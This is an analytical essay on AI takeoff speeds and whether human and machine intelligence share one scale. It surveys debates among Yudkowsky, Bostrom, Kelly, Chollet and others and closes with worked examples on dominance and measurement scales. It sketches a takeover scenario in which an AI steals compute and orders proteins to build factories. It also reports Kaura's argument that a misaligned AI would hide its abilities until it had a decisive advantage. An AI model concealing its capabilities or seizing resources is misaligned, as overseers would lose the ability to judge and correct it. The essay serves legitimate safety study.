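# Whether a hard takeoff is plausible if human and machine intelligence share no single scale

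## What a hard takeoff is, and why it seems to need a scale

A hard takeoff is a hypothetical, very fast transition from artificial intelligence (AI) that roughly matches people to AI that far surpasses them. A soft takeoff is the same transition spread over years or decades, with many intermediate systems in use. In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson debated at length which to expect, with Hanson arguing for a gradual takeoff. Scott Alexander's essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes how Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, later took up Hanson's side, though he still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

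### Good's argument

The idea behind a hard takeoff is much older than the debate about it. I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, published *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 1965. He wanted such a machine built soon, and he opens by claiming that human survival depends on it. The paper's best-known paragraph, which Yudkowsky (2013) quotes at the start of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, contains a three-step argument.

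1. Call a machine ultraintelligent if it far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities, so an ultraintelligent machine designs machines better than any person can.
3. It can therefore improve on the best machine that people have made, which is itself. Its successor can do the same again, and human intelligence falls far behind.

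Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The term now means accelerating growth in AI ability caused by AI systems improving AI.

Good thought that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but as Yudkowsky notes, many people have since questioned it. Good compared his machine with any single person, but computers come from industries that employ many thousands of people, and a machine could outperform each of them without outperforming all of them together. The gains might also shrink. If each new machine brings half the improvement of the one before, the total gain is at most twice the first, and the process dies out. Yudkowsky calls the general case of shrinking returns the "intelligence fizzle".

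The three steps also don't depend on speed, and would hold just as well if each new design took forty years. So an intelligence explosion is different from a hard takeoff, although it is the usual reason for expecting one.

### How fast is hard?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the clock in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). By superintelligence he means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest, and by takeoff he means the transition to it from human-level machine intelligence. *Superintelligence 6*, a post from an online reading group that went through the book chapter by chapter, lists his three speeds:

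- a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries;
- a moderate takeoff lasts months or years;
- a fast takeoff lasts minutes to days.

Bostrom's categories of takeoff speed seem to leave out takeoffs that last weeks. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely but that he could not exclude a slow one. The reading-group post lays out his reasoning as a ten-step argument, which its writer did not find convincing.

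Much of the apparent disagreement about takeoff is only a difference in how writers use words. "Hard" usually corresponds to Bostrom's "fast". Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, says a hard takeoff takes minutes, hours or days and a soft one perhaps many months or years, with no precise boundary between them. A takeoff lasting eight months would be moderate for Bostrom and soft for Sarma, but writers who use "hard" loosely would call it hard. Christiano defines a slow takeoff by how quickly world economic output doubles, and his "slow" can describe a change that might be over in a few years.

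The speed of a takeoff matters because it determines what people could do while it is happening. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Developers today patch the jailbreaks they find and ship the fixes with the next version, and in a slow takeoff they could keep doing so. In a fast one, they might have to fix every jailbreak before release, because the system could soon be too powerful to modify safely.

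Timing a takeoff also requires a start and a finish, and Bostrom's definitions help less with identifying these than they appear to. Daniel Kokotajlo, who listed the same three speeds for the research group AI Impacts, remarked that the criteria for saying a takeoff has occurred are generally ambiguous.

### Four claims under one name

People who say "hard takeoff" usually mean more than speed. Yudkowsky describes the scenario they tend to have in mind. A single AI system becomes able to improve itself and keeps getting good returns from doing so. It rewrites its own software and buys or steals time on vastly more hardware. By the time these easy gains run out, it is clever enough to work out how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some of which deliver within seventy-two hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories, which make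 faster processors and much else.

That story makes four separate claims, and each can be true where the others are false.

A hard takeoff happens quickly. Hanson once modelled an economy in which software copies of human brains do the work, so anyone with a computer can add a skilled worker. He concluded that the world economy would double in a matter of months. Yudkowsky points out that the model produces this growth without including anyone smarter than the people alive now.

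A **discontinuity** is a single step much larger than the earlier trend predicts. A takeoff can include one and still be slow overall. Bostrom considers the case where researchers have nearly everything in place and then find one last key insight. Suppose that insight takes a system from barely holding a conversation in the morning to doing a competent clerk's work by evening, but getting from there to anything superhuman takes thirty years of ordinary engineering.

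**One project.** The transition happens inside a single company, laboratory or machine. *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) describes the old dispute as being between a breakthrough within a small group and a continuous acceleration spread more widely. Hanson doubted Bostrom's book mainly because he did not believe that one project could quickly match the capacity of the rest of the world. But a government that held a monopoly on AI research and improved its systems a little every year would also fit the claim, even though its progress would be slow and without jumps.

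**Height.** A hard takeoff ends with machines far above people in intelligence. A soft takeoff can end there too, after sixty years and the work of a hundred firms. A fast takeoff can stop short of that level if machines quickly match the best human professionals but further gains then take far more resources.

The four do support one another. A large enough jump makes the passage faster, and it probably puts whoever made the jump ahead of everyone else. This is presumably why the four are usually discussed together. It is also why an argument against one is so often mistaken for an argument against all four.

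### Fast progress without a jump

People most often confuse speed with discontinuity. Evidence that technologies usually improve by small steps is a reason to doubt a jump, but it doesn't show that the transition will be slow.

A quantity that doubles every month grows about four thousandfold in a year without ever departing from its trend. Yudkowsky uses a physical example, the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. A reactor's behavior depends on the average number of new neutrons that each neutron gives rise to. Below one, the neutron count levels off. Fermi's team brought the figure to 1.0006, and the count doubled every two minutes until they shut the reactor down twenty-eight minutes later, after rising about sixteen thousandfold. It rose that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons arrive late. If the neutrons released immediately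 had been enough to reach 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, just as smoothly but too fast for anyone to reach for the control rod. The example shows that smooth growth can leave no time to respond. It is not evidence about AI, and Yudkowsky warns that he intends no argument by analogy.

It also illustrates a case between a jump and a steady trend. As the figure passes one, the neutron count starts to follow a curve that keeps climbing instead of flattening, but there is no sudden jump. Some people who expect a "discontinuous" takeoff have this kind of bend in mind, where progress starts to drive further progress without any single giant step. The word "discontinuity" is best kept for such a step.

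In *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander uses the face of Mount Everest to show that a continuous change can still be steep. Each point is only slightly higher or lower than the point a millimetre away, but you still would not want to ski down it. He was reviewing a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year. This forecast is continuous and counts as moderate on Bostrom's list, but most governments would find it very fast. CeSIA accordingly treats speed and continuity as separate properties of a takeoff.

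From outside, fast but smooth progress can be hard to tell apart from sudden jumps. If a laboratory releases a model every two months, the public sees progress in steps, even if the laboratory's internal results improve smoothly. If they improve fast enough, each release looks like a breakthrough.

### The line with people marked on it

All these descriptions use words for height and distance. AI starts below the human level, passes it and ends far above it. Bostrom draws this as a curve of machine intelligence against time. The curve climbs past the human level, then past the "crossover", where the system makes most of the improvements to itself, then past the capacity of all human civilization, and finally reaches what he calls strong superintelligence. Putting people, civilization and a future machine on one vertical axis assumes that they all have amounts of the same thing. Bostrom's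 equation for takeoff gives the rate of change in intelligence, which also requires intelligence to be a quantity.

Sarma explicitly assumes that AI systems have a level of intelligence. He insists that takeoff speed refers to the rate at which this *level of intelligence* changes, as distinct from the changes people notice in the world. He argues that a hard takeoff could disrupt society less than a soft one if designers have given the systems the right goals, because more intelligent systems would act with more insight and skill. That argument depends mostly on the condition about goals. But if he is right about what the term means, nobody can measure a takeoff by its effects, and takeoff speed would be undefined if there were no level of intelligence.

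A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* argued that nobody can model an intelligence explosion without first measuring intelligence, and showed that this is awkward even for computers that differ only in power. The more powerful computer might be twice as smart, because it computes twice as many square roots in the same time, or it might be smarter by a fixed amount, because it can forecast the weather a set number of days further ahead. The first measure compares the computers by ratio and the second by difference, so growth that looks explosive in one set of units may be linear in the other. Someone replied that productivity might be a better measure than intelligence, and someone else objected that economic value is a poor guide to intellect, citing professional sport.

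People and machines differ in more than power, which makes them harder to rank on a single scale. Good knew this in 1965. In a remark collected at organism.earth, he gives the machine the advantage in speed and accuracy for routine calculation and man the advantage in imagination. These are two ability profiles, or lists of levels on separate skills, and they don't establish which is higher overall. His definition of an ultraintelligent machine avoids the problem because the machine must outdo people at everything. But the problem arises before that point, with machines that are better than people at some things and worse at others, as every machine so far has been.

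The technology writer Kevin Kelly, among others, has argued from this unevenness that the line does not exist. People who take fast takeoff seriously have also criticized the line. *Taboo "human-level intelligence"*, a post on a forum where much of this debate took place, asks writers to give up the phrase because human ability covers a wide spectrum, intelligence has more than one dimension, and an ordinary calculator is better at arithmetic than anyone. The post adds that an AI could be dangerous without outperforming all people in every discipline.

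Rob Bensinger of MIRI went further in a comment on Christiano's 2018 post. He called Bostrom's definition of takeoff a poor one, in part because "human-level intelligence" is "a bad concept". He also objected to the endpoint, because Bostrom uses "superintelligence" sometimes for a mind that greatly exceeds individual humans in nearly every domain, and sometimes for one that vastly exceeds the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom also leaves unclear which humans he means. The threshold is fixed if he means the humans of 2014, but it moves if he means the people alive at the time, with whatever AI they have by then. In that case, a machine could improve enormously without ever crossing the threshold, because its rivals keep pace.

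Bensinger did not doubt that change could be fast. He summed up MIRI's position as the view that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can work across most fields, would destroy or save the world within five years of its development. But he wanted other markers: whether the system can match the technical abilities of an average engineer in at least one rich, messy area of real-world science, and whether it is strong enough to stop anyone else from deploying a competing system. An observer could check both without placing the system or the engineer on a general scale of intelligence.

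At least one committed believer in rapid progress, then, thought he could drop the human level and keep the rapid progress. It is less obvious whether he could keep the rest of the hard takeoff claim. That claim has four parts: that the passage is fast, that it contains a discontinuity, that it happens inside one project, and that it ends far above people. Which of these need a common scale for human and machine intelligence? The one-project part seems not to, because who owns the machines looks like a fact about companies and governments. Measuring speed requires a start, a finish and the time between them, and Bensinger's markers may provide the start and finish. A discontinuity is a step larger than the trend predicts, so somebody must have been measuring something, though perhaps not intelligence. "Far above people" seems most likely to need a common scale, because it sounds most like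 a distance.

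## The argument that without a single scale there is no takeoff

Some critics of the hard takeoff argue that without a single scale of intelligence, no machine can be above people in general, so none can rise above them quickly. Kevin Kelly made this argument in April 2017 in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for WIRED that he also posted on his own site as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) defend the argument's main premises with more care, but they don't use them to rule out rapid progress.

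Neither text lays the argument out in steps, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Intelligence consists of many different abilities.
2. There is no non-arbitrary way to combine those abilities into one ranking.
3. So "smarter than humans" has no definite meaning.
4. A hard takeoff is a rapid rise to "smarter than humans".
5. So the claim that a hard takeoff will happen is either empty or false.

The claim that a hard takeoff will happen is empty if nothing could count as one, and false if people know what would count but it won't happen. These objections need different support, and Kelly moves between them. He calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless concept, but ends by putting the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero, though very low. A meaningless claim has no probability, so he presumably believes the weaker claim that superhuman AI is unlikely.

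The argument about the scale is only part of his essay, in which he identifies five assumptions behind the fear of a superhuman AI and answers each with a counter-claim.

| Assumption | Kelly's counter-claim |
|---|---|
| AI is already becoming smarter than people, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| AI will be general-purpose, as people are | People are not general-purpose, and AI won't be either |
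| Silicon can carry human intelligence | Cost will limit any copy of human thought in another material |
| Intelligence can grow without limit | Every dimension of intelligence is finite |
| An exploding superintelligence could solve most problems | Intelligence is only one ingredient of progress |

The computer scientist Ed Felten replied in Princeton CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* that superintelligence could exist even if all five counter-claims were true, because it only has to outperform people, not be humanlike or unlimited. This answers the last four claims. But if "smarter than humans" meant nothing, as in the first claim, "outperform people" would need explaining too. The case for calling a takeoff meaningless therefore depends on the first claim.

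### Many abilities

As a test, Kelly proposes ranking eight animals, including an octopus, a gorilla, a parrot and a squirrel, from least to most intelligent. He knows of no scientific evidence for any such ranking, although zoologists have found large differences in how animals think. A squirrel can remember for years where it put several thousand acorns, which is far beyond any person, but it is not very intelligent in most other ways.

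He also compares the ladder of intelligence to the old ladder of evolution, with fish on a low rung and people at the top. A better picture of evolution is a disk with every living species on the rim, because each has the same three billion years of ancestry. This comparison is weaker than the animal test, because equal ancestry doesn't stop a zoologist from ranking species by weight or running speed. It wouldn't prevent a ranking by intelligence either, if intelligence were that sort of quantity.

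Chilson and Schwitzgebel use an example closer to AI, comparing vision with solving word puzzles. Working out the shapes and positions of objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, as engineers discovered when they tried to make computers do it. Solving a word puzzle also takes intelligence, but it's hard to see why the two abilities should be different amounts of the same thing. Leaving vision out of "general intelligence" wouldn't help, because it would exclude a large part of what most people's minds do.

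Leading believers in superintelligence accept that intelligence is not a single quantity. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and one page of its online supplement, *Is "intelligence" a simple scalar quantity?*, says that intelligence is not a scalar, meaning a single number. Its writers agree that more hardware may not always produce smarter AI and that greater intelligence may not always bring greater power, but they deny that any of this will stop AI near the human range.

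Felten was less sure about machines. Human intelligence might have many parts without machine intelligence having the same ones, and he thought researchers might some day find a single capability that outperforms people at nearly everything. When he wrote, researchers mostly built a separate system for each problem. One language model now handles many kinds of task, but it still has many abilities rather than one, and it is stronger in some than in others.

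### No neutral way to add them up

A trait can have many parts and still allow a ranking. Universities, for example, rank applicants by adding up their marks on several exams. The critics therefore have to show that there is no way of adding up the parts of intelligence that everyone should accept.

To show that intelligence has no single scale, Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a serious attempt to build one, called Model X. It divides all thinking into types of task, gives each type a weight, measures how well a system does on each, and combines the results, perhaps with a rule that gross incompetence at something important lowers the total. If Model X gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, somebody else can always produce a Model Y that is about as plausible but gives a very different number.

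A single scale of intelligence depends on which tasks it includes. People do well at the things people need to do, in the places where people live. They fail quickly in interstellar space, the deep sea or the Earth's crust, and they can't detect electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. A list of tasks that leaves these out favors people. Covering every possible goal and environment would require dividing and weighting them, and nothing in nature determines how. Chilson and Schwitzgebel conclude that general intelligence is a real matter of degree, but that it varies in so many ways that any single number for it is partly invented.

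A graph of an intelligence explosion would show intelligence growing exponentially over time. Without an ordering on the intelligence axis, they write, "it can't be intelligence that grows exponentially". An ordering alone would not be enough, because exponential growth also requires a measure of how much more intelligent one system is than another. But even if intelligence can't grow exponentially, computing power, research output or the number of tasks that machines can do might, and a takeoff might consist of that growth.

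Yudkowsky thinks that some minds can be ordered without choosing weights. He was answering François Chollet, creator of the neural network software Keras, who argued in his 2017 essay *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* that all intelligence is specialized. Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) compares four ways of predicting a series of coin flips.

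- A fixed rule always gives heads a 73% chance. Nothing beats it on a coin that lands heads 73% of the time, but it does badly on most other coins.
- Laplace's rule of succession begins with no opinion about the coin. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). Four heads and no tails make that 5/6, and 150 heads and 75 tails make it about 2/3. After a couple of hundred flips it does almost as well as the fixed rule on the 73% coin, and it can also learn a 7% coin.
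- A person sees patterns. If the coin keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule settles on a one-in-three chance of heads for every flip, while a person soon predicts each flip with near-certainty.
- Solomonoff induction is an ideal method that no real computer could carry out. It favors sequences that short programs can generate, so it would eventually learn any pattern with a short enough program behind it.

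Each method works in a wider range of worlds than the one before, and Yudkowsky says this gives an informal ordering from less to more general, at least where the gaps are large. He ranks people above octopuses in the same way, because people, unlike octopuses, can walk on the Moon.

Yudkowsky's ordering is real but limited. The fixed rule still does slightly better than the other methods on the coin it matches, so ranking it last means treating their small loss there as unimportant. All four methods also do the same kind of task. When two minds each succeed where the other fails, ranking them requires deciding whose successes are broader, which again requires a list of tasks and environments. The ordering therefore works best for very unequal minds and helps least with the mix of strengths and weaknesses that AI systems have had so far.

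### Trade-offs between abilities

Chollet's second argument would make the idea of a hard takeoff false instead of meaningless. The "no free lunch" theorem, proved by David Wolpert and William Macready, establishes that no problem-solving method beats chance when its results are averaged over all possible problems, so a method that does better on some problems must do worse on others. Chollet inferred that general intelligence doesn't exist. He argued that an octopus is specialized in being an octopus and a person in being human, and that a human brain placed in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days.

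The computer scientist Scott Aaronson found this use of the theorem annoying, writing that it amounts to the trivial fact that nothing beats brute-force search on random problems. In his reply, Yudkowsky uses the coins to explain why that fact matters so little. If all possible sequences were equally likely, a thousand heads would be as likely to be followed by tails as by another head, and nobody could learn from experience. The real world has regularities, and a mind that is good at finding them does worse only in worlds that don't exist. As for the octopus, Yudkowsky expects that people could learn to operate an octopus-shaped robot from a control panel, as they have learned to fly aeroplanes, and he asks what would follow if an AI needed three days to master such a body.

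Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) make a more recent version of the claim that people are specialized, one that doesn't deny machines can surpass them. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they argue that people seem general only because they can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, and it isn't especially hard to write a program that plays far better. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk have objected that the brain is general in a different sense, since it could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people never have enough of these, so they handle only a tiny part of all possible problems.

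Their chess example also counts against Kelly's suggestion that human intelligence might already be at or near the maximum, since human chess ability was nowhere near it. The more specialized human intelligence is, the less reason there is to expect human ability to be the limit on tasks that evolution never prepared us for.

Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, tried to make the trade-off argument without relying on the theorem. In an essay from July 2017, now on his site The Intrinsic Perspective, he asks readers to imagine a superorganism that is fitter than every existing species in that species' own environment. It would have to resist heat better than the bacteria around deep-sea vents, survive more than a tardigrade, multiply faster than bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Nobody could build this creature, because a feature that helps in one environment is usually a disadvantage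 in another. Hoel thinks that brains and neural networks face the same difficulty, and that specialists would outcompete any general mind.

Hoel presents this objection as an expansion of Kelly's, but it is a different one. Hoel accepts that a single measure of intelligence can be written down. He describes one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which adds up an agent's performance on all possible problems and gives simpler problems more weight. Einstein would score rather low on it, because most possible problems resemble finding two pixels of the same color on a television screen. Hoel argues that nothing could score extremely high. If he is right, superintelligence is impossible even though it can be clearly defined.

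A reader of Hoel's essay pointed out that trade-offs haven't stopped people from being better than lizards at a huge variety of problems. This seems to be the crux. There may be a boundary beyond which every gain in one ability reduces another, but people could be a long way inside it. In the same way, a half-empty factory can make more cars and more trucks until it reaches full capacity.

The blogger Kaura, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, gives reasons to think that the human boundary comes from biology. Larger brains use more energy, produce more heat and have to fit through the birth canal. Smaller neurons would allow denser wiring, but they are already near the size at which they start to fire at random. People also need much of their mental ability for getting along in groups, and groups can think together only through language, which is slow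 and vague. Machines wouldn't share most of these constraints. They might also switch between ways of thinking to suit a task, whereas a person can't temporarily trade memory for creativity. Kaura also uses the superorganism example against the argument, since human civilization already comes fairly close to being one. Tardigrades may outlive people in a catastrophe, but people can clear them from a square kilometre if they want to.

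These are good reasons not to treat human limits as limits on all minds, but they don't show where the limits on machines are, which Kaura admits nobody knows. The evidence since 2017 has gone partly against Hoel. He had cited the difficulty of getting a network trained on one task to do well on another. In a later note to the essay, he concedes that single systems now do very well on many tasks. He now expects AI equivalent to people in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

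### Whether "smarter than humans" means anything

If there is no neutral way to add up abilities, "smarter than humans" may have no clear meaning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel find three faults in the related phrase "human-level intelligence". Its meaning shifts, because people stop counting an achievement as intelligent once a machine manages it, as happened with chess. It is vague, because nobody knows how to weigh a machine's strengths against its weaknesses. And it is arguably unprincipled, because it makes one species the standard. Apes presumably have general intelligence too, and a standard based on apes might not include spelling.

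All three faults are real, but a vague term can still have clear cases. No exact population separates a town from a city, but Tokyo is clearly a city. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves say that chess programs and driverless cars are narrower than people by almost any plausible measure. If that judgment holds under every sensible choice of weights, a judgment that some machine surpasses people could too. A machine that was far better than people at nearly everything would rank higher under both Model X and Model Y. Felten gives an example of the simplest case, known as dominance: any major-league center fielder is better than he is at every skill the position needs, and so is a better center fielder.

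The vagueness therefore matters most when a machine is ahead of people in some ways and behind in others. This makes "human-level", the supposed starting point of a takeoff, harder to define than "far above people", the supposed end.

The critics' own forecasts also make sense only if the phrase means something. Kelly predicts that no single AI will outperform people at everything they do, just as no single machine can beat an average person at every physical task, even though machines as a group can outrun, outlift and outcut anyone. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think systems with mixed abilities are much more likely than one that outperforms people at virtually all intellectual tasks. Both forecasts could turn out wrong, which means the kind of AI they doubt could exist. Goldfeder and colleagues, after rejecting human generality, even propose a "superhuman" target for the field, an AI that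 can learn to exceed people at anything important that people can do, which weights tasks by their importance.

Yudkowsky has mostly answered the critics by comparing people with other animals. The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes that animal intelligence isn't a single number either, but says people are still far ahead of chimpanzees. He had made the same point to Chollet by noting that octopuses don't have nuclear weapons. He told Chollet to "call it what you like" if he didn't want to call the difference an intelligence gap. Kaura likewise finds little comfort in calling higher intelligence a different thinking style if that style lets a machine get its way against people.

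The reply succeeds against the claim that minds can't be compared, because humans decide where chimpanzees may live, however we weight the two species' mental skills. But this shows a difference in practical power, which can come from things other than intelligence. Chollet argued that most human intelligence is stored in civilization, in books, tools and institutions, and that a clever person raised in the jungle would be "but a hairless ape". On that view, much of the gap between people and chimpanzees is a gap between their societies, which took thousands of years to develop. Yudkowsky answers that an AI could have its tools built in, with a much faster connection to them than people have to theirs. That is plausible, but the comparison with chimpanzees doesn't establish it.

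### Whether a takeoff has to be a rise in intelligence

The argument also assumes that a takeoff is by definition a rise in general intelligence. By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred the term "capability gain", meaning how a system's power grows as it gets more resources and more optimization. His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. Within three days it was far better than any person. We can judge its skill by whether it wins, without a theory of intelligence.

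So a machine can go from below people to far above them in days at one skill with a clear measure, and an observer can time it. Yudkowsky asks why a more general system couldn't overtake people at reasoning and scientific investigation in the same way. He sees no sharp difference between the problems, only increasing breadth. But at least one difference matters for speed, because a Go program can play a full game and learn the result entirely on a computer, and most scientists can't test their ideas that way.

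In his last counter-claim, Kelly rejects "thinkism", his word for the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds back progress. A biologist who wants to know how a cell ages has to wait for cells to age. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Simulations help, but they run faster than reality only by leaving things out, and somebody has to check them against the real thing. Kelly applies the same point to AI itself, since inventing new kinds of mind also takes experiments and data.

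This is probably his best argument against a hard takeoff, but it doesn't depend on the missing scale and would apply equally if intelligence were as easy to measure as height. Yudkowsky answers that experiments slow progress without stopping it. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster, with computers to work on but no new experiments in physics or biology, and guesses that progress might speed up only fifty times. Even that would fit a decade of work into about ten weeks.

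Kelly also doubted that AI was growing exponentially. In 2017 he could find exponential growth only in the resources going into AI, and experts he asked agreed that they had no metric for intelligence. The inventor Ray Kurzweil told him that AI advances by levels, and that each new level requires exponentially more computation and algorithmic complexity. Kelly took this to be almost the opposite of an explosion. Evidence about particular abilities can settle parts of this dispute, whether or not those abilities add up to one quantity.

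A commenter on Kaura's post based a better argument on the many parts of intelligence. If a mind is a large collection of partly specialized systems, engineers will improve it one part at a time. Its overall ability will rise gradually, and no single threshold will separate the unintelligent from the intelligent. Different uses will call for different mixtures, so there will be many AIs, and it will be harder for any one of them to improve all of itself alone. This argument leaves "smarter than humans" meaningful and gives a reason to expect that machines will get there without a jump. It could be wrong if some of the parts matter much more than the rest.

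### Savant systems and the missing warning

Kelly offered his argument partly as reassurance, but the philosopher Susan Schneider finds a similar picture of AI worrying. Schneider (2024) writes in *From LLMs to the Global Brain* that, in the usual story, engineers first build an artificial general intelligence that is functionally or behaviorally indistinguishable from a normal human mind. The system then improves itself and rapidly becomes superintelligent. She calls the first stage "strict AGI" and argues that AI may never pass through it.

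Schneider considers today's chatbots general already, in the sense that dogs and octopuses are: they combine information from different subjects and senses and respond flexibly to new situations. But their mix of strengths and weaknesses is very different from a person's. A chatbot can write a ten-page paper in seconds, but it also invents facts, flatters its users and occasionally behaves erratically in ways that normal adults don't. Schneider calls chatbots "savant systems" because they combine extreme abilities with serious deficits. Chilson and Schwitzgebel prefer "strange intelligence", noting that many autistic people object to the idea of the savant.

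Engineers might repair a savant system's deficits, but that wouldn't make it strict AGI, because its strengths would still be far beyond human. They would have to weaken it on purpose to make it match a person, and Schneider can't see why anyone would. So a savant system could become superintelligent without being humanlike. People who expect strict AGI to come first could miss what is "right before our eyes".

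If intelligence had a single scale, a machine that came to surpass humans would have to pass the human level overall at some moment, even if its mix of skills was unlike ours. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare this to climbing a mountain, where hikers can take different paths but everyone who reaches the summit passes the three-quarter mark. They reject the single scale, so on their view there is no well-defined human level to pass.

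Belief in a single scale can also make people misread the evidence. Researchers can make an image classifier label a picture absurdly by altering it in ways no person would notice. Critics have taken such mistakes as proof that the systems understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that people fall for optical illusions, yet nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. Someone who judges a system by its most absurd error will rank it far below people, and may keep it there even as its other abilities far exceed theirs.

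If there is no human-level stage, nobody can safely wait for it as a warning, so Kelly's premises are no reason to relax. But they are no reason to expect a fast takeoff either, because losing a warning sign makes a change harder to foresee without affecting how long it takes.

Other signs may replace the lost one. Felten expected machines to overtake people gradually, in one dimension after another, and people can notice each overtaking. How much warning that gives depends on whether they are watching the skills that matter, which for Kaura are those used to predict and influence the real world, and on whether the system reveals those skills. Kaura argues that an AI whose goals differed from its makers' would have a reason to hide its abilities until it had a decisive advantage. In that case, a takeoff that had been going on for years could look like an explosion to outsiders.

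## How profiles can be compared, and what a scale adds

Suppose a person and two AI systems, X and Y, take tests of programming, planning and persuasion. Each test is scored out of 100.

| | Programming | Planning | Persuasion | Average, equal weights | Average, weights 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| System X | 90 | 30 | 50 | 56.7 | 70 |
| System Y | 95 | 70 | 65 | 76.7 | 84 |

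The last two columns are composite scores, each combining several numbers into one. These two use chosen weights, but a composite score can also come from fitting a statistical model, as the Epoch Capabilities Index for AI systems does.

One profile dominates another if it is at least as good on every skill and better on at least one. X is far ahead of the person at programming and behind at the other two skills, so neither dominates and the two are incomparable. With equal weights, X scores slightly below the person, and with 60% of the weight on programming, it scores well above. If the other two skills split the remaining weight evenly, X ranks above the person when programming gets more than 40%.

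Y dominates the person. Its smallest lead is five points, in persuasion, so it stays at least five points ahead whatever the weights are. Y is therefore superhuman under any weighting, at least for these skills and this person, but whether X is human-level depends on the weights. So Chilson and Schwitzgebel's objection to composites affects only X.

Weighting every test equally is still a choice, because the result depends on how each test is marked. Suppose the examiners had marked planning out of 50. The person would then have 30 points for it and X would have 15. With no change in ability, the averages would now be 50 for the person and 51.7 for X, so X moves ahead. Adding up scores assumes that a point on one test is worth the same as a point on another. Dominance doesn't require that assumption, because it only compares scores on the same test. It holds under any change in marking that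 still gives better work a higher mark.

Dominance depends on the list of skills. If we add a test of folding laundry, on which the person scores 60 and Y scores 10, Y no longer dominates. The verdict on Y still holds up fairly well, because Y keeps the higher average as long as laundry gets less than a quarter of the total weight and the original three skills share the rest equally. Few people would give laundry as much as a quarter. Dominance also depends on the person. Y doesn't dominate a champion programmer who scores 97, and Good's ultraintelligent machine would have to beat that programmer too.

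At the start of a takeoff, people dominate the machine. The machine becomes incomparable with them when it first overtakes them at something, and it dominates them once it has overtaken them at everything on the list. Any choice of weights must put the "human-level" moment somewhere between those two dates. If the dates were three weeks apart, changing the weights could move that moment by at most three weeks. In reality, machines passed people at arithmetic generations ago, so the choice of weights can move it by decades. The date on which a machine passes people at the last skill doesn't depend on the weights.

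### Order, gaps and ratios

Dominance establishes who is ahead, but not by how much. People who predict a hard takeoff usually also make claims about size, for example that there will be a jump or that machines will end up far above people. Whether a measure can support these claims depends on the kind of scale it uses.

| Scale | Everyday example | What the numbers mean | A claim that needs it |
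|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Finishing places in a race | Order only | The machine passed people in March |
| Interval | Temperature in Celsius | Order and the relative size of gaps | This year's gain was ten times last year's |
| Ratio | Weight in kilograms | Order, gaps and multiples | The machine's ability doubles every month |

Finishing places in a race don't show whether the winner was ahead by a second or an hour. A rise from 10 to 20 degrees Celsius is as large as a rise from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of water. Weight has a true zero, so one sack can weigh twice as much as another.

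Chess is a rare case of an ability measured on something like an interval scale. As Yudkowsky notes, a given gap in Elo points in theory gives the stronger player the same chance of winning whether both players are weak or both are strong. A 200-point gap therefore has a definite meaning, but a player with twice another's rating is not twice as good in any particular sense.

Most tests offer less than this. Their scores rank systems, but the step from 70 to 80 may not represent the same gain in ability as the step from 80 to 90. The last questions on a test may be much harder than the others, or may contain mistakes.

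### What relabelling changes

If a scale is only ordinal, we can replace every score with a different number and lose no information, as long as we keep the order. For example, if an AI system scores 1, 2, 4, 8 and then 64 in successive years, we could just as well record its scores as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Last step, in years of progress at the previous year's gain |
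|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 64 | 14 |
| Base-2 logarithm | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Rank order | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

On the original scale, the system gained 4 points in year four and 56 in year five, so the second gain equals fourteen years of progress at the year-four rate. On the logarithmic scale, which counts doublings, it equals three years. If we number the scores in order, there is no jump. All three rows describe the same system doing the same things on the same dates.

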